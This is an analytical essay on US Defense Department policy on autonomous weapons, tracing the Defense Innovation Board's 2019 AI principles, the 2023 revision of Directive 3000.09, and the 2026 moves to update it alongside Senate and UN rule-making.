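Charles Allen, a senior Pentagon lawyer, opened the Stanford session with the humanitarian argument that using a technology is more ethical than refraining if it advances values such as the protection of civilians. The Board reprinted the same argument from a 2018 American paper, along with five questions for judging a new weapon, such as whether it reduces unnecessary suffering and helps distinguish civilians from combatants. The argument supports only weapons for which the answers are favorable.

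Niewood (2019) gave concrete examples in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, written for a nonprofit that does research for the government. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By some reports, the ship's system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had only moments to decide. Niewood suggested that a missile with an AI seeker might have recognized an airliner and turned away. He also imagined a Claymore mine with a sensor that let it explode only if the targets were adult-sized and armed.

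The best reply is probably in Walsh's written comment. He accepted that smarter weapons could spare civilians, but argued that none of the benefits require full autonomy, since AI could be used to decide when *not* to attack. Kosmyna likewise said that semi-autonomous weapons could achieve the same benefits. Niewood's examples actually support this argument, because in both the AI prevents an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead. The crew of the *Vincennes* had chosen the target, and a missile able to abort the attack would still have been semi-autonomous under the Directive.

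Suchman asked the Board to distinguish accuracy in hitting a target from accuracy in identifying a lawful one. The improved Claymore illustrates her point, because a farmer with a rifle is also adult-sized and armed. It would still be an improvement on a tripwire, which cannot tell a farmer from a child. The Future of Life Institute added that people often assume AI will reduce civilian casualties, but nobody has proved it. Casualties also depend on how commanders behave once they have the technology, and the institute worried that distance from the fighting could make them readier to use force.

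The Department's argument is stronger where the alternative to an autonomous weapon is a cruder one. If jamming prevents an operator from choosing each target, a commander might have to either send a Harpy or shell the whole area, and the Harpy would probably kill fewer civilians. Walsh's reply does not cover this case. The Board offered no evidence on how often commanders would face such a choice.

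### Rivals who might build them anyway

The Board worried about keeping America's technological advantage and about how easily AI spreads to other countries. It did not present these concerns as reasons to reject a ban, but others at Stanford came close to doing so. Mira Lane of Microsoft said that if adversaries built autonomous weapons, the United States would have to respond with suitable technology.

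Walsh answered that other countries' use of chemical weapons does not oblige the United States to use them. Chemical weapons are also simple to make, but treaties and sanctions have limited their spread. He thought nets might be the best defense against a swarm of drones. As for America's lead, he told the session that AI is easy to copy, so Americans should expect to be "on the receiving end" of these weapons.

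He is right that a ban can be useful without being perfect, but a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than one on chemical weapons. Inspectors can test for a nerve agent, whereas a drone that waits for an operator to approve its targets may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner might remove the approval step with a software update.

### The objection to machines that kill

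None of this answers the moral objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it does so accurately and within the law. The Red Cross committee told the Board that people must make the decisions to use force, because moral responsibility and human dignity depend on it. Two weeks after the vote, Wareham delivered a statement in Geneva for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), saying the coalition was driven by the threat these weapons pose "to our very humanity", not by fears of "killer robots running amok".

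The Board came closer to this view than one might expect. It listed human dignity among the principles that still apply to AI, and wrote that "for moral and legal purposes, the use of force requires human deliberation". Campaigners could agree with that sentence, but the Board did not say whether someone must deliberate about each person who may die or only about whether to launch the weapon. Requiring deliberation only about the launch would allow many autonomous weapons. Requiring it for each person would be very demanding, since even a gunner who shells an enemy position does not consider each soldier in it. Campaigners could reply that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment.

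### After the vote

Neither the Campaign nor Human Rights Watch appears to have published a response to the Board's report. Klare wrote in December 2019 that the Board had "sought a middle course", opening the way to wider military use of AI while trying to reassure skeptics that this could be humane. He did not criticize the Board for leaving out the treaty his own association had requested.

The Campaign probably saw little value in the Board's principles. On 18 October, less than two weeks before the vote, Kosmyna had called on governments at the United Nations to negotiate a ban. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), she called additional "guiding principles" "a form of diplomatic treading water". She was speaking of the talks between governments, but the Board considered the principles from those talks the closest counterpart to its own.

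Three days later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments* (2019) said that only a new treaty would prevent "a future of killer robots". It also repeated a finding by PAX, one of the Campaign's members, that Microsoft, which had an executive on the Board, and Amazon were among the companies most at risk of helping to develop such weapons.

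By then the Campaign doubted that the Geneva talks could produce a ban. In August it had said it was looking at the UN General Assembly and other routes to a treaty. In its November statement it urged governments to consider how to make progress elsewhere and announced a meeting of its members in Argentina the following February.

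## Adoption, the 2023 revision and the 2026 order to update the Directive

On 21 February 2020, less than four months after the Board's vote, the Secretary of Defense adopted all five principles in a memorandum. The Department kept the principles' names but changed their wording.

### What the Department adopted

Under "responsible", the Board had written that human beings should exercise appropriate judgment and answer for how the Department of Defense builds and uses AI, and for the results. In the adopted version, which the Department later reprinted in the 2023 Directive, "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. "Will" is firmer than "should", but the adopted version omits the reference to results, which widens the gap in responsibility that the Board's scheme had already left. It also replaces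 "human beings" with the narrower "personnel" and does not mention contractors, although the Board had wanted them to help settle responsibility from the outset.

The Department dropped the amendment to the "governable" principle that Board members had debated on the day of the vote. The Board's final text called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The Department's version does not mention humans and calls only for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is almost exactly the draft that Hillis had found too vague.

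Shanahan, the director of the Joint AI Center, told reporters that the principles were deliberately broad to avoid binding soldiers to restrictions that might become outdated, according to PBS. That is a good reason to leave out technical detail, but the question of whether a person can stop a weapon will not become outdated quickly. Suchman, who had spoken at the Board's Stanford session, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. Shanahan also said that the principles were helping the Department regain support from the technology industry, as Mattis had hoped.

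### The 2023 revision

The Directive did not change in substance until 25 January 2023, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Department of Defense must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release.

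The 2023 revision kept the rule on appropriate levels of human judgment, changing only "shall" to "will" to suit the Department's style guide. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 Directive, wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that a change to this language would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations on it. The Department still did not define "appropriate".

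The 2023 revision also kept the senior review but changed some of the signatories. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff now signs instead of the Chairman. The Department had split its acquisition office in 2018, so the under secretary for research signs at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

The main addition was the AI principles. Scharre notes that nobody had been sure how they related to the Directive. The new version reprints all five and applies them to any weapon that uses AI. Reviewers must confirm before development that the weapon's sponsors have plans to follow the principles, and before fielding that its use of AI will be consistent with them. The principles still don't apply to a Harpy without AI, but a related new rule does. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use technology that the relevant personnel can audit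 and explain.

Other additions made the review easier to carry out. Officials can use a flowchart to work out whether a weapon needs senior review, and a new working group of policy, legal, testing and other staff can advise them. If they decide a weapon is exempt, they must record the decision. Klare told Breaking Defense that the changes were probably meant as "a green light" to project managers, who would now know which criteria they had to meet. In 2019 the Department said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since.

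The Department also tightened some requirements. A weapon must now complete its attacks within the area, and not only the time, that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. Scharre concludes that the Department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits in time and space. The Red Cross committee had asked the Board for such limits, but it wanted governments to agree on them, whereas the Directive leaves them to the commander. An approved weapon must also go through senior review again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

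However, the 2023 revision weakened the requirement for testing and training. In 2012 the Department wrote that they would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, but in 2023 it wrote that they would provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The weaker wording is perhaps more honest, given the Board's warning that it may be impossible to test some combinations of AI systems adequately.

### Wider exemptions

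More weapons can now avoid senior review. The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons was based on the assumption that people were on site and could shut the weapon down by hand. The new version also exempts weapons that defend a base or ship from another location over a network. If an enemy cuts the network, such a weapon may still fire with nobody there to stop it. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could save lives during a missile attack, or kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

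The Department also exempted supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles and vessels, provided they target equipment and not people. The exemption for bases and crewed ships covers only sudden or massed attacks, but this one has no such limit. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies, with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and its makers would not have needed senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside.

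The 2023 revision dropped the 2012 rule against a weapon choosing new targets after losing contact with its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to act autonomously. A drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed therefore still needs that review, unless another exemption covers it. But designers no longer have to prevent this behavior, and whether the exemption applies depends on what they intend.

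The waiver also became broader, because the Department of Defense dropped the exception for the legal review. A separate paragraph still requires lawyers to review new weapons, so the change may matter less than it seems.

### Reactions to the revision

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new Directive "an inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It welcomed the limit on area but repeated its earlier complaints about the waiver and the undefined standard of judgment. It wanted two prohibitions that the Directive does not contain, one on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and one on autonomous weapons that target people.

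It also noted that the Department had deleted several references to "control". For example, the 2012 text had warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers to unauthorized parties interfering with the system's operation. An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. This distinction had also been disputed in Geneva, and the deletions removed some of the language that campaigners might have quoted against the Department.

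Human Rights Watch's complaint about the new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker. The group feared that it would leave out harm to civilians near an intended target, but the definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase the group did not quote.

Wareham, the Campaign's founding coordinator, told Breaking Defense that the Directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to stop the weapons from spreading. The first point is consistent with Horowitz's statement to reporters that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

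The following month, Ousman Noor, the Campaign's government relations manager, wrote more harshly of the US Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments that the United States had just presented to other governments. He called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and Gizmodo ran the quotation under a headline about "the Pentagon's directive" instead of the declaration. The Campaign complained that the declaration did not prohibit weapons that target people or those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The State Department issued the declaration that November, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

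Meanwhile, Congress passed successive defense acts that required the Department to report any change to the Directive within 30 days, to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to disclose any waiver.

### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Department released a strategy for adopting AI faster. According to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, the strategy did not mention the five principles and required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The principles still applied to weapons through the 2023 Directive. But suppliers who accepted the new language could no longer forbid particular military uses, which would leave only the law and the Department's own policies as limits.

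One official told Defense One that the Department simply wanted to decide for itself what was lawful and which safeguards to use. That is reasonable for a military to want, but it makes the Department's safeguards more important. A former official thought testing standards mattered most and that the policy language was "window dressing" as long as those standards stayed high. In May 2025, the Department had halved the office that oversees testing, but the former official did not consider this a problem in itself because the services do the initial tests.

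Around this time, the Department merged the Board with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

In February the AI company Anthropic and the Department fell out, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's researchers had worried that the Department might ask them to alter their tools in ways that violated the company's guidelines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the experts the Board had consulted in 2019. A supplier that refused to allow its model in such weapons would impose a stricter limit than the Directive does.

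### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. It gave the Department 90 days to update the Directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The 2012 version had lasted ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be out of date six months after it is written, which is a good argument for frequent reviews. But weapons take years to develop, so if the rules change often, designers might face different ones at the second stage of senior review than at the first.

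A Department official told NOTUS that, under the Directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". No version of the Directive has required this. Campaigners and reporters had made the same mistake for years, but this time the Department made it, while rewriting the policy.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. The letter is mostly about American interests. He warned that weapons fielded in haste might kill American troops or civilians in allied countries, and that those countries might then close their bases to the United States. He added that an adversary could manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident.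 Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Department had staff assigned to prevent civilian harm from these weapons.

### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that would put senior review into law, so that changing the requirement would take an act of Congress rather than the Department's revision of its own Directive.

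The committee's draft would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is closer to the Board's principle that people should exercise judgment than to the Directive's rule that designers must make that judgment possible. The draft also goes further than either in stating what a weapon needs. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene or stop it, and take manual control, and there must be records of how it selected its targets. Read strictly, these requirements seem to exclude a Harpy that nobody can contact after launch. They do not specify whether one operator may oversee a dozen weapons.

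The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a question on which the Board had taken no position. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons, however, and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It gave much of the responsibility for testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still saw a case for legislation to make humans central to decisions about the use of force. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when he spoke.

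### The case for changing only the definitions

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published during the 90 days, recommends a narrower update. Its best example concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may hunt for each tank separately, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group their operator selected or now choosing targets themselves. The Department has good reason to settle this question, because the answer could determine whether the swarm needed senior review.

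The article also discusses Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and attack targets on their own, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The 2023 revision partly addresses such cases, because a weapon with an autonomous mode does not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But this rule applies only if the Department regards the capability as an intended mode.

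Definitions help less with software that recommends targets or plans attacks, the issue in Project Maven, because the Directive classifies weapons and this software may not be part of one. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. Even if a person approved every attack, redefining "autonomous" would not show how much judgment each approval involved.

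### After the deadline

The 90 days ended in early September. By early December the news had apparently not reported a new text, so the 2023 version was presumably still in force. The Department was nevertheless preparing to use drones on a much larger scale. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for them was due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

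On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, thirteen years after they first agreed to discuss the subject. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. The decision falls short of the binding treaty the Campaign had called for in Geneva but does not rule one out.
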